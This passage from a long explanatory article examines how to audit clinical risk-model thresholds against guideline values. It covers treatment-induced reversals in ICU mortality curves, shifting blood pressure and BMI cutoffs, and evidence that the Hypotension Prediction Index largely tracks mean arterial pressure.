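| eICU | 1.000 | 0.515 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| NHANES | 0.996 | 0.709 | – | – |

The boosting machine was far more accurate on all three datasets. Because of how the scores were built, the gap is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on real outcomes.

The two columns for the gated formulas should agree, since the method, data and search size are the same. In eICU, however, one column shows a useful model and the other shows one barely better than chance, and the article doesn't explain the discrepancy. The article also gives another MIMIC-IV figure, about 0.88, for a search of 500,000 formulas. With the larger searches, the difference from AutoScore was no longer statistically significant.

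In the comparison with the boosting machine, the gated formulas appear to have gone wrong in eICU by labeling every patient high-risk. They classified 89.6% of patients correctly and had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of 0.945. Labeling everyone high-risk would give exactly these figures if 89.6% of the patients were high-risk. In NHANES, the formulas classified 96.8% of people correctly but had an F1 score of 0.011, which means that they labeled almost nobody high-risk and that only about 3% of people were.

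These proportions conflict with the case studies, where the same score cutoffs give high-risk shares of 59% in eICU and 65% in NHANES. The sensitivities and specificities in the case studies may therefore refer to different labels from those in the accuracy tables.

The thresholds in the audit probably come from the larger searches, which predicted the composite score itself. In those searches, the gated formulas explained 82% of its variation in MIMIC-IV, 72% in eICU and 71% in NHANES. The best competing formula-search programs explained 95%, 90% and 85%, respectively. A version of Deng and colleagues' program without gates explained 77%, 74% and 65%, so the gates seem to have helped in MIMIC-IV and NHANES but not in eICU, which supplies six of the 13 thresholds.

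### How the thresholds changed between versions

Deng and colleagues' first preprint, posted in October 2025, assessed seven thresholds and found five within 10% of the guideline value, a much better result than four of 13. The lactate threshold in MIMIC-IV was 1.89 mmol/L in the preprint, about 6% below the guideline value, but is 4.72 mmol/L in the published article. The preprint's guideline value for waist was 94 cm, the federation's figure for European men, and it later became 88 cm.

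Either lactate threshold can sound reasonable. A value of 1.89 agrees with the sepsis definition, and 4.72 could flag the sickest patients. An explanation given after seeing the threshold is weak evidence when the other value would have had one too.

A revised version of the preprint shows how a threshold can be misreported between the formula and the table. Deng and colleagues describe their top-ranked MIMIC-IV model as having a lactate gate at 4.7 mmol/L with a steepness of 3.83. In the raw formula they print, the gate with that steepness acts on the output of another gate, whose input is vasopressor use. Lactate appears in several places in the formula, but never inside a gate.

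The conversion to mmol/L is also doubtful. The gate's standardized location is −0.03, almost exactly the average, so the average lactate would have to be about 4.7 mmol/L. But according to the case study, 46% of patients were at or below 2.0 and only 12% were above 4.7. For the average to be 4.7, that 12% would need an average lactate of at least 15 mmol/L, which is extremely high.

The published article has a different example for MIMIC-IV, a formula with no working gate, but still reports a median lactate threshold of 4.72. It is unclear how many of the gates included in that median act on lactate.

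In the published eICU formula, the gates for lactate and vasopressor use have the same standardized location, −0.0784, and the gates for breathing rate and for a mixture of heart rate and creatinine share another, −1.4398. These values would be unlikely to match to four decimal places if the program had tuned each gate to its own measurement, so it may have reused a few constants. In that case, the formula's lactate threshold of 3.4 mmol/L mostly reflects the average lactate in the dataset, and it would match a guideline value only if the guideline value happened to be near that average.

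The revised preprint lists the triglyceride threshold of 29.9 as "log-scaled", and the article lists the same number in mg/dL. The mg/dL label must be right, or nearly so, because the natural logarithm of 150 is only about 5. But a reader of the preprint would have seen a figure labelled as logarithmic compared with 150 mg/dL.

The first preprint also reported how often each gate appeared. The program kept the ten best formulas from each run, or 100 per dataset. A gate on mean arterial pressure appeared in only 6 of the 100 and a gate on HDL cholesterol in 3. Since one run contributes ten formulas, all six pressure gates could come from variants of a single formula. A narrow range such as 69.1 to 70.0 mmHg is less impressive when the other 94 formulas predicted the score without that threshold. The published article's main results table omits these counts.

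### Related comparisons

Few other studies compare thresholds from data with guideline values, but *Beyond fixed thresholds* (2025) comes close. Clinicians often summarize readings from wearable glucose monitors as the share of time a person spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In this study, researchers searched for the two cutoffs that best preserve the differences between people's glucose readings, and found 96 and 170 mg/dL. By Deng and colleagues' measure, the upper cutoff would be green (6% off) and the lower one red (37% off).

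The study then tested both pairs of cutoffs against the participants' blood fats, which had not been used to choose them. Time in the usual range was almost unrelated to blood fats, whereas time between 96 and 169 mg/dL had a modest but statistically significant relationship with triglycerides. This is a better test than agreement with a guideline, because the new cutoffs could have failed it. Passing it still doesn't establish 96 mg/dL as a treatment threshold. The lower consensus limit exists to warn of dangerously low glucose, and a cutoff can describe differences between people well without serving that purpose.

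*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* has a stronger design for the outcome. It audits two models that help clinicians at Stanford Health Care decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for future care. Clinicians supplied the labels by reviewing patients, so the labels did not come from a formula based on the models' inputs. The auditors also calculated beforehand how many patients to review, and asked clinicians for feedback on the results. One of the models uses albumin, a blood protein, among many other inputs. However, the audit evaluates this model at a low and a high threshold on its score, and does not compare an albumin threshold with a guideline value.

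### Steps of a sound audit

Deng and colleagues advise auditors to treat a model's thresholds as hypotheses. They recommend reporting the median and range of each threshold, its deviation from the guideline value and a simple check of how risk differs on either side. The problems in their own results suggest a longer procedure:

1. **Choose the guideline values first.** Record each value's source, unit, purpose and intended patients before looking at the model's thresholds. Use the same value for the same kind of patient, and separate values for men and women where the guideline has them.
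2. **Check the outcome.** Find out exactly how the developers defined it. If they calculated it from the model's inputs, look for guideline cutoffs in the calculation, and repeat the audit with an independent outcome such as death or a clinician's diagnosis.
3. **Confirm that the model works.** Measure its accuracy and calibration on patients it was not trained on, and make sure that it doesn't give everyone the same advice.
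4. **Trace each threshold back to the model.** Check that it acts on the named measurement, that the unit conversion is right and that the advice changes for real patients when they cross it. For a conditional threshold, report the other inputs as well.
5. **Count how often the threshold appears.** Train the model repeatedly on different samples of patients and report, for example, "in 7 of 10 runs, with a median of 2.4 mmol/L and a range of 1.9 to 3.1". Count separate runs, since formulas from the same run may be near-copies. A hospital that buys a finished model can't retrain it, but can still calculate the conditional thresholds for many of its own patients.
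6. **Report the difference in physical units and in patients.** State which value comes first as a patient gets worse, and what share of patients fall between the two. A percentage deviation can help to sort a long list but shouldn't decide the verdict.
7. **Compare both values on the same patients.** Give the sensitivity and specificity at each, with margins of error. Include a simple alternative, such as the average of the measurement, to see whether the model's threshold does any better.
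8. **Test the explanation.** If the developers say that a late threshold is an alarm for extreme risk, check that other inputs catch the patients it misses. If they don't, treat the threshold as a fault.

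## Why guideline values can mislead as a reference

In a threshold audit, a close match with a guideline value counts in a model's favor, but the match may reflect treatment as well as the disease. Doctors act on guideline values, their treatment changes who dies, and a model trained on hospital records learns the resulting pattern. Guideline values also change over time and differ between populations.

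### How treatment changes a risk curve

Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose creatinine is 4.0 mg/dL or higher and nobody below that, and the treatment prevents 60% of deaths. In this invented example there are 1,000 patients in each group:

| Creatinine, mg/dL | Deaths without treatment | Does the hospital treat? | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.9 | 80 | No | 80 |
| 2.0–2.9 | 140 | No | 140 |
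| 3.0–3.9 | 200 | No | 200 |
| 4.0–4.9 | 260 | Yes | 104 |
| 5.0–5.9 | 320 | Yes | 128 |

Without treatment, deaths rise steadily with creatinine. In the records, deaths rise to 200 and then drop by almost half at 4.0 mg/dL, where treatment starts. A model trained on these records correctly learns that patients at 4.5 mg/dL die less often than patients at 3.5 mg/dL. With a risk threshold of 15%, it sends alerts only for patients between 3.0 and 3.9 mg/dL.

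If the hospital uses the model to decide whom to treat, the 2,000 sickest patients lose the treatment that made them look safe, and deaths among them rise from 232 to 580. Treating the 3.0–3.9 group instead prevents 120 deaths if the treatment works equally well there, leaving a net increase of 228 deaths.

This model could still do well in an audit. One of the two points where its advice changes is 4.0 mg/dL, the hospital's treatment threshold, so the deviation is 0%. But the change is in the wrong direction, because the alert stops there instead of starting. The AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem either if the test patients came from the same hospital and received the same treatment.

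Doctors seldom follow a cutoff so strictly. If they treated a quarter of the patients in the 3.0–3.9 group, half of those in the next group and everyone above that, the deaths in the records would be 80, 140, 170, 182 and 128. The sudden drop becomes a hump, which is harder to trace to a particular treatment rule.

Statisticians sometimes use such jumps to measure how well a treatment works. *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs* (2014) considers British family doctors who prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins to patients with a risk score above 20%. If every doctor keeps to that limit, the jump in LDL cholesterol at 20% is the drug's average effect on patients near the limit. The position of the jump depends only on the prescribing rule, so if doctors moved the limit to 15%, the jump would move too, with no change in anyone's biology.

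### Jumps and reversals in hospital records

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for these patterns in four real datasets. The oldest covers pneumonia patients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The other three are successive versions of the MIMIC intensive care records, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. The MIMIC versions together span about three decades.

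For each dataset, they trained an explainable boosting machine to predict death, because this kind of additive model can learn sudden jumps that smoother methods miss. They then ran two tests on the curve for each measurement.

The test for jumps replaces the curve around a suspected jump with a straight line and compares how well the two versions fit the recorded deaths:

*T* = log-likelihood with the jump − log-likelihood with the straight line

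A positive *T* means the deaths fit the jump better. The test for reversals looks for a point where the curve stops rising and starts to fall. It ignores dips, since a dip in the middle of a curve is usually the healthy range. Lengerich and colleagues estimated each curve's uncertainty with 100 rounds of resampling.

| Measurement | Patients | Pattern in the risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Pneumonia | Lower above 5 mg/dL |
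| Creatinine | Intensive care, newest data | Highest at 3–5 mg/dL, then falls sharply |
| Sodium | Intensive care, all three datasets | Rises above 145 mEq/L, falls from 150, and is lower above 155 than at 145 |
| Urea nitrogen | Pneumonia | Rises steeply from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then flat to 80 |
| Urea nitrogen | Intensive care, oldest data | Rises steeply from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat to 100 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia | Jumps up below 80 mmHg |

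(Urea nitrogen is another waste product that the kidneys clear. For sodium, 1 mEq/L is the same as 1 mmol/L.)

The sodium and creatinine reversals contradict basic medicine, since a sodium of 155 mEq/L is more dangerous than one of 145 if untreated. Lengerich and colleagues therefore checked which treatments patients in the newest dataset received. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes once sodium reached about 150 mEq/L, where the risk starts to fall. Their use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL. The increase at 6 fits the falling risk well, but the one at 3 fits less well because the risk is highest between 3 and 5.

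In the newer intensive care data, the steep rise in risk for urea nitrogen shrank, and the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, although one at 80 remained. Human biology did not change in those years, so plausible reasons are better treatment and changes in which patients the hospital admitted. The creatinine reversal grew stronger between the second and third datasets, which Lengerich and colleagues attribute to more effective treatment of the sickest patients.

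In an earlier study, *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) found similar jumps in the oldest MIMIC data. They reported that the risk of death climbs as systolic pressure approaches 175, 200 and 225 mmHg and drops a little after each value. They think doctors start more aggressive treatment at these points. Lengerich and Caruana also worked on that study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

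### Other causes of a misleading threshold

A reversal may also have causes other than treatment. People on long-term dialysis can live for years with a creatinine above 5 mg/dL, and some of them are in intensive care for a less dangerous reason, whereas a patient at 4 mg/dL may have kidneys that just failed. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar effect for AIDS, which their model linked to a lower risk of death. Doctors told them this was probably correct, because AIDS is more treatable than other reasons for being in intensive care.

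The jump in blood pressure risk is harder to explain by treatment. If doctors began an effective treatment when blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg, deaths should decrease below that value, but they increase.

Missing data can also produce a false threshold. Agarwal and colleagues found a sudden dip in risk at a PF ratio of 332. This ratio measures how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Most patients never had it measured, and the dataset recorded the average value, 332, for them. Doctors had often skipped the test because the patient's lungs seemed fine, so the risk at that value was low. An auditor who didn't know this might compare 332 with 300, a standard cutoff for acute lung injury, and report a deviation of only 11%.

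Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove from observational records what caused the patterns, and they call for prospective studies in different settings. Their results come mainly from intensive care, and their account of how doctors decide on treatment is simplified. Some apparent jumps may come from ranges with very few patients, although resampling helps identify them.

Lengerich and colleagues also don't want hospitals to abandon simple scores, which help staff make quick and consistent decisions. But they think a jump or reversal can show where a treatment threshold is in the wrong place. In their simulations, the best threshold is where the risks with and without treatment are equal, and starting treatment there produces no jump. If deaths drop suddenly at the threshold, as in the example above, patients just below it would probably have benefited from treatment too.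 This reasoning leaves out the treatment's cost, which they list as a subject for future research.

### Why this supports disclosure

According to Lengerich and colleagues, any accurate model trained on the MIMIC data has learned that severely raised sodium is safer than moderately raised sodium. They prefer readable models because a clinician can see the predicted risk falling as sodium rises and object. A disclosed threshold such as "alert stops above 150 mEq/L" would also let a clinician spot the error. The sodium error is a better argument for disclosing thresholds in physical units than the triglyceride fault found by Deng and colleagues, because it could direct care away from the patients who need it most.

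An auditor who can run a model could find the same reversal even if the model is a black box, by testing sodium across its whole range in small steps. The halving shortcut could miss it.

If auditors find a distortion in an additive model, developers can redraw the curve by hand, for example so that predicted risk doesn't fall as sodium rises above 150 mEq/L. But they can't tell from the records alone how high the curve should be, because few patients with severely raised sodium go untreated.

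A comparison with guideline values would miss distortions in yes-or-no inputs, because these inputs have no threshold to compare. In the pneumonia data, for example, a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%, probably because these patients got more aggressive care.

### Blood pressure: a value that keeps changing

Blood pressure categories, for example, vary with a guideline's year and publisher. *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time* (Flacco, Minoia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 guidelines from the United States, Europe and international bodies. The table combines some of its findings with two newer announcements, the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) and the International Society of Hypertension's *ISH publishes new global hypertension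 practice guidelines* (2026). Each pair of figures gives systolic pressure (as the heart beats), then diastolic pressure (between beats).

| Year | Publisher | Hypertension starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | World Health Organization (WHO) | 160/95 mmHg |
| 1993 | WHO and International Society of Hypertension | 140/90 mmHg |
| 2017 | American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association | 130/80 mmHg |
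| 2025 | The same American bodies | 130/80 mmHg |
| 2026 | International Society of Hypertension | 140/90 mmHg |

A person with a blood pressure of 135/85 mmHg has stage 1 hypertension under the American guideline but "elevated blood pressure" under the international one. By the American definition, 46.7% of adults in the United States have high blood pressure.

The choice of guideline can change an audit's result. The metabolic formula of Deng and colleagues has a gate at a systolic pressure of 126 mmHg, which is 3% below the current American value, 10% below the current international value and 21% below the 1978 value. Their color scheme would mark the gate green against either current value but red against the 1978 value.

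NephJC's *PREVENT, Detect, Treat* points out that cardiovascular risk rises continuously from about 115/75 mmHg. Nothing in the body changes suddenly at 130 or 140, so we would not expect a jump at either number in a model that learned only the biology. A committee that picks one of them is deciding how much risk justifies a diagnosis or treatment. The 2017 change relied mainly on SPRINT, a large trial of more intensive treatment, and critics said it would lead to overdiagnosis in people at low risk.

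The diagnostic value may also be the wrong reference. The International Society of Hypertension still defines hypertension as 140/90 mmHg, but where resources allow, it now recommends medication for most people with confirmed readings of 130–139 systolic or 80–89 diastolic. People at low cardiovascular risk first try three months of lifestyle changes. For an auditor looking for the point where the recommended treatment changes, 130/80 is therefore often a better reference than 140/90.

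Some guideline values themselves depend on a risk model. Flacco and colleagues note that the 2017 American guideline recommended drug treatment from 130/80 mmHg for people with cardiovascular disease or a ten-year risk of at least 10%, and from 140/90 mmHg for everyone else. Comparing a model with only one of these values would therefore be wrong for many patients.

### Body mass index: a value that depends on the population

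Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. The usual cutoffs are 25 kg/m² for overweight and 30 for obesity. According to *COVID-19 Outcomes in Minority Ethnic Groups*, the cutoff of 30 dates from 1993 and is based on studies of almost exclusively White populations.

*Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk* tested how well it suits other groups, using the health records of 1,472,819 adults in England who did not have type 2 diabetes at the start. The researchers modeled how the rate of new diabetes cases changes with BMI in each ethnic group, adjusting for age and sex. They then found the BMI at which each group has the same rate as White people at 30:

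| Group | BMI with the same diabetes risk |
|---|---|
| White | 30.0 |
| Black | 28.1 |
| Chinese | 26.9 |
| Arab | 26.6 |
| South Asian | 23.9 |

The calculation is similar to the one for a conditional threshold. The results apply to diabetes, and the values could differ for another disease. About 91% of participants were White, so the estimates for the smaller groups are probably less certain.

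The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England's health service, now uses lower BMI cutoffs for people with an Asian, Middle Eastern, Black African or African-Caribbean background. *Identifying and assessing overweight obesity and central adiposity* sets the cutoffs for these groups at 23 kg/m² for overweight and 27.5 kg/m² for obesity. NICE calls this a practical measure, and the single obesity cutoff is a compromise, slightly below the diabetes-equivalent value for Black people and 3.6 kg/m² above the one for South Asians.

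The BMI threshold of 27.2 kg/m² reported by Deng and colleagues was green against the usual overweight cutoff of 25. It is yellow against the cutoff of 23, which it exceeds by 18%, and it nearly matches the obesity cutoff of 27.5. The same threshold could therefore be reasonable for one patient but flag another too late. Waist cutoffs have a similar problem. Tillin, Sattar and colleagues warned in *Ethnicity-specific obesity cut-points in the development of Type 2 diabetes* (2014) that the conventional cutoffs of 88 and 102 cm may underestimate risk in people who are not of European origin.

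### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

Agreement between a model's threshold and a guideline value is good evidence against gross errors, such as a wrong unit. It also suggests that the model's advice will resemble current care near that value, provided the advice changes in the right direction. But it is weak evidence that the value is medically right, because the model may have learned the value from doctors who follow the guideline.

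An auditor can test whether a threshold reflects a treatment habit by checking whether treatment rates change at the same value, as Lengerich and colleagues did. A stronger test is to retrain the model on data from a hospital or period with a different treatment rule. If the threshold moves with the rule, it reflects a treatment habit, which is a less likely explanation if the threshold doesn't move.

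The reference value may itself come from data on treated patients. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* reports that SOFA-2's developers aligned its revised cutoffs with the risk of death. Those deaths occurred among patients already in intensive care, so a model trained on similar records could match the score partly because both reflect the same treatments.

A disagreement between the model and the guideline doesn't by itself show which is wrong. Before concluding that the model is wrong, an auditor should check that the guideline is current, applies to the same population and concerns the same action. If so, the auditor should then look near the model's threshold for missing values that were filled in, small numbers of patients and changes in treatment.

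The direction of a disagreement determines how urgent it is. A model that alerts earlier than the guideline may cause unnecessary work and treatment, but one that stops alerting as patients get sicker could deprive them of care that is keeping them alive. A hospital shouldn't use the second kind until someone has explained the reversal and corrected the model's advice.

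## What cannot be checked when a risk score is opaque

A hospital can correct a reversal, or any other badly placed threshold, only if someone finds it. Finding it is harder when the score is opaque, meaning that its users cannot see or reproduce its derivation. Outside researchers have learned a lot about two opaque commercial scores, but it took them years. Anesthesiologists use the Hypotension Prediction Index for warning that a patient's blood pressure is about to drop, and hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to look for early signs of sepsis.

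### Three sources of opacity

A score can be opaque for different reasons:

- Trade secrecy: the developer knows the formula but doesn't publish it.
- Complexity: the formula may be public, but it has too many parts for anyone to follow, such as a thousand decision trees.
- Missing documentation: the formula may even be short, but nobody recorded something a reader needs, such as the unit of an input or the way the developers chose their patients.

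Many scores have more than one of these problems, and each problem gets in the way of an audit differently:

| Check | Secret formula | Complex formula | Missing documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the advice changes | Needs permission to run the model, or a record of its scores | Needs a computer search | Impossible to calculate if the score threshold is unknown |
| Agreement with guidelines | Same obstacle | Result varies from patient to patient | Unclear which guideline value applies |
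| Unit errors | Conversions inside the software are hidden | A wrong unit can give a believable score | Unclear which unit the model expects |
| Double counting of a clinician's suspicion | The list of inputs may be hidden | Inputs are known, but not how much each one matters | Unclear whether an input is a test result or only an order for the test |
| Changes after an update | Needs both versions, run on the same patients | Many small changes with no obvious pattern | Users may not know that there was an update |

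An auditor with permission to run a model can change one input at a time and see how the score changes, even if the model is secret or complex. But the auditor cannot learn this way which patients the developers left out of the training data.

Some unit errors are harder to notice in more complex models. In the invented logistic regression for pneumonia, a creatinine of 168, entered in the wrong unit, pushed the risk of death to almost 100%, which would look suspicious. But a model built from decision trees, with a highest creatinine cut point of 4 mg/dL, would treat 168 the same as 4.1, so the patient's score would look like that of anyone with failing kidneys.

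### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences developed the index for use in a patient monitor. The software analyzes the arterial waveform, the curve of blood pressure over each heartbeat, and gives a score from 0 to 100. A score of 85 sets off an alarm, which means the patient's MAP is likely to fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute within about the next 15 minutes.

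The formula is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. Its developers examined 3,022 features of the waveform and about 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23, which the company has not published. An auditor also can't test the formula by entering a MAP of 70 mmHg, because the software takes a whole pressure curve as input, and many different curves have the same average. The practical alternative is to record the index and the MAP simultaneously in real patients.

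When the developers introduced the index in 2018, they reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, found one of the graphs behind that figure hard to believe. It showed the index catching more than 60% of hypotensive events at one possible alarm setting, with practically no false alarms (a specificity of about 100%).

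They found a likely explanation in the 2018 paper's account of its data. The developers had trained and tested the index on two kinds of moment:

- moments 5, 10 or 15 minutes before hypotension, whatever the patient's MAP was at the time
- the midpoints of 30-minute periods without hypotension, in which MAP stayed above 75 mmHg throughout.

Patients whose MAP dipped to 70 mmHg and then recovered fit neither description and were left out. As a result, every patient in the selected data with a MAP below 75 mmHg went on to develop hypotension.

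An invented example with 1,000 moments shows the effect:

| Current MAP | Hypotension follows | No hypotension follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75 mmHg | 60 | 180 |
| 75 mmHg or above | 40 | 720 |

A plain alarm at 75 mmHg has a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 25% (60 of 240 alarms). The developers' selection rule would remove the 180 false alarms in the top right cell. Without any change in the alarm or the patients, this would raise the specificity and positive predictive value to 100% and the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80.

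Enevoldsen and Vistisen thought the selection had also distorted the model. If a MAP below 75 mmHg predicts hypotension perfectly in the training data, the other features can only make the prediction worse in that range. They therefore suspected the index was little more than the current MAP on a different scale. They couldn't confirm this from the formula. They knew the developers had considered MAP as a feature, but not whether it was among the final 23, so they made their case with simulated data.

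This critique was possible despite the secrecy because the developers had published how they selected their data. Missing documentation was a bigger obstacle with the later studies. Of the eight further validations Enevoldsen and Vistisen knew of, three used the same selection, and three had similarly improbable curves but didn't specify how they had chosen the moments without hypotension. One study avoided the bias and found an AUROC of 0.77, although it included only 77 hypotensive events.

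Only one of the eight, *Ability of an Arterial Waveform Analysis-Derived Hypotension Prediction Index* (Davies, Vistisen and colleagues, 2020), compared the index with the current MAP. Vistisen co-wrote it before becoming a critic. The index had an AUROC of 0.926 and MAP had 0.807, but of the two curves, only the index's had the improbable shape.

Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) report in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* that an erratum retracted the primary conclusion of a published validation study. The retracted conclusion probably came from the 2020 study, since no other validation on the 2022 list had found the index better than MAP.

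### A plain alarm at 72 or 73 mmHg

Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion in *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*. They recorded the index and the MAP in 100 patients having noncardiac surgery, then checked which of several simple MAP alarms, each with a different threshold, was on and off at the same times as the index's alarm. The alarm set at 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time.

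The 97% agreement includes the time when both alarms are silent. If each alarm were on for 10% of an operation, two unrelated alarms would still agree 82% of the time. Alarms that agreed 97% of the time would share about 85% of their "on" time, which is still a close match.

The two methods also predicted hypotension about equally well. For events within five minutes, the AUROC was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for the current MAP. The positive predictive value was 31.9% for the index alarm and 32.9% for a MAP alarm at 72 mmHg, so about two in three alarms were false with either method. Mulder and colleagues concluded that a MAP alarm at 72 or 73 mmHg could replace the index.

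The change in MAP over time had an AUROC of only 0.66. The developers had compared the index with this measure in 2018, so the index had looked good partly because the measure predicted poorly.

*AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* calls the close relationship between the index and MAP a "mirror effect". It cites a rank correlation of 0.99 in 100 surgical patients, so sorting the readings by MAP gives almost exactly the reverse of sorting them by the index.

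The monitor also has a stricter alert, which performs better. If the index stays at 85 or above for 40 seconds, a message appears on the screen. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, studied both alerts in 91 patients with 448 hypotensive events. The message was correct 56% of the time, compared with 27% for a plain alarm at 72 mmHg.

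Most of this advantage came from the delay. When Rellum and colleagues required the MAP to stay low for 40 seconds too, the plain alarm was correct 50% of the time and gave just as much warning. Current monitors don't offer such a delay for MAP alarms, so for now the pop-up is the better of the two alerts available to clinicians. Both gave little warning, with the pop-up appearing on average 2.6 minutes before the hypotension it predicted.

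### The developers' reply

The developers and several clinical researchers responded with a much larger analysis of 2,022 patients and more than four million readings, *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024). Five of its 14 authors worked for Edwards, and the company paid the publication fee. This time the researchers started from each reading and looked forward to see whether hypotension followed, as a clinician would, and they included patients with a MAP between 65 and 75 mmHg.

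For predictions five minutes ahead, the AUROC fell from 0.957 with the old method to 0.923 with the new one, which Davies and colleagues consider a small loss. But specificity fell from 95% to 84%, so the share of uneventful readings that triggered a false alarm roughly tripled, from 5% to 16%. The current MAP had an AUROC of 0.932, slightly higher than the index's 0.923.

The results of the four comparisons are:

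| Study | AUROC, index | AUROC, MAP | Correct alarms, index at 85 | Correct alarms, MAP at 72 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues (2020) | 0.926 | 0.807 | – | – |
| Mulder and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.88 | 32% | 33% |
| Davies and colleagues (2024) | 0.923 | 0.932 | Under 30% | – |
| Rellum and colleagues, instant alerts | – | – | 31% | 27% |

The "under 30%" figure comes from the 2024 study's supplementary data, as cited in *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*, a 2025 review by Mukkamala, Schnetz and colleagues. The review also concludes that the index performs much like a MAP alarm set at 72 to 73 mmHg.

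Davies and colleagues deny that the index just reproduces mean arterial pressure (MAP). They say that none of its 23 features is the mean, systolic or diastolic pressure itself, and that all of them are mathematical combinations. Outsiders can't verify this. Even if it is true, a formula can come close to MAP without having it as an input, because MAP is roughly the diastolic pressure plus a third of the difference between systolic and diastolic.

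A better argument is that patients with the same MAP can have very different scores. At 75 mmHg, the index ranged from 7 to 98, but a few outliers among four million readings could produce that range. MAP accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. The rest could reflect other information, but the index did not have a higher AUROC than MAP.

They also argue that the high AUROC for MAP is a statistical effect, because any slowly changing measurement predicts its own future. For example, the current heart rate predicted a heart rate below 60 ten minutes later with an AUROC of 0.973. This is true, but an index that closely follows MAP benefits from the same effect. The effect is also no reason to ignore MAP, since a clinician wants an accurate prediction regardless of why it is accurate.

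They also object on practical grounds that treating every patient at 72 mmHg would cause a lot of unnecessary treatment, because only 18% of readings at 72 mmHg were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. But an alarm set at 72 also sounds at 67 or 68 mmHg, where hypotension is closer, so 18% understates how often the alarm is correct. And if fewer than 30% of the index's own alarms are correct, treating every patient at an index of 85 would cause much the same problem.

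The strongest evidence for the index is a test of how many patients each method classifies correctly. The index outperformed MAP by 7.6% when false alarms and missed events counted equally, and by 45% when the researchers gave uneventful readings ten times the weight. The index may therefore help reduce false alarms, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the weights chosen.

### Whether the index helped patients

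In most randomized trials, patients spent less time with low blood pressure when doctors used the hypotension prediction index. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. Those treated with the index spent about 20 fewer minutes below 65 mmHg. However, the doctors knew which patients were in which group, and the researchers rated these results at high risk of bias.

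The index did not clearly improve patients' health. The odds of kidney injury were 15% lower with the index, but the margin of error runs from 36% lower to 13% higher. Complications, deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly either.

These two findings come largely from different patients. The blood pressure results cover seven trials with 617 patients, so the remaining trial had 917. In *Beyond the numbers*, Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2025 trial of exactly that size, which found no reduction in kidney injury, complications or deaths. They point out that its published report lacks detailed figures on how much hypotension the patients had. It is therefore unclear whether the index failed to prevent hypotension in that trial or prevented it without protecting the kidneys. Patients in the index group also received more drugs to raise blood pressure, which could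 have offset some of the benefit.

Mukkamala and colleagues roughly estimated the trade-off for any method with 80% sensitivity and specificity. Even if treatment always worked, about 20 of every 1,000 surgical patients would avoid an injury, while 150 who were never going to have hypotension or an injury would be treated.

### What a disclosed threshold would have shown about the index

Edwards could have stated in 2018 that an index of 85 typically corresponds to a MAP of about 73 mmHg. Any anesthesiologist could then have compared that with the usual limit of 65 mmHg and asked why a hospital shouldn't just raise its existing alarm by 8 mmHg. Critics took four years to raise the problem in detail, and a full comparison with MAP thresholds didn't appear for about six.

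Mukkamala and colleagues describe a 2009 contest to predict low blood pressure in intensive care. The winners relied on the patient's most recent mean arterial pressure (MAP) and achieved a sensitivity and specificity of around 80%.

Publishing the formula alone would not have been enough, because its features are combinations of waveform measurements and none of them is a MAP threshold. The company would have had to run the index on patient recordings and tabulate its scores against MAP. The supplement to the 2024 reply contains such a table, so the calculation is feasible.

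The figure of 73 mmHg would also have needed a range, because it describes the index's typical behavior rather than a strict boundary for every patient. Even with that figure, researchers would have had to follow patients to learn that two-thirds of the alarms are false.

Even a plain MAP alarm may need different thresholds for different people. Mukkamala and colleagues describe a method that uses the current MAP and a few facts about the patient to estimate the risk of hypotension within five minutes. At the same MAP, the risk was higher for older and sicker patients, so their alarms should sound at a higher MAP. The thresholds vary by patient, but they are in mmHg and a hospital could print them on one page.

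### The Epic Sepsis Model

Mulder and colleagues could find a matching threshold because one measurement dominates the index. The same approach would not work for the Epic Sepsis Model, which combines many kinds of data. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018. Like the index, that version was a logistic regression with a secret formula. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert.

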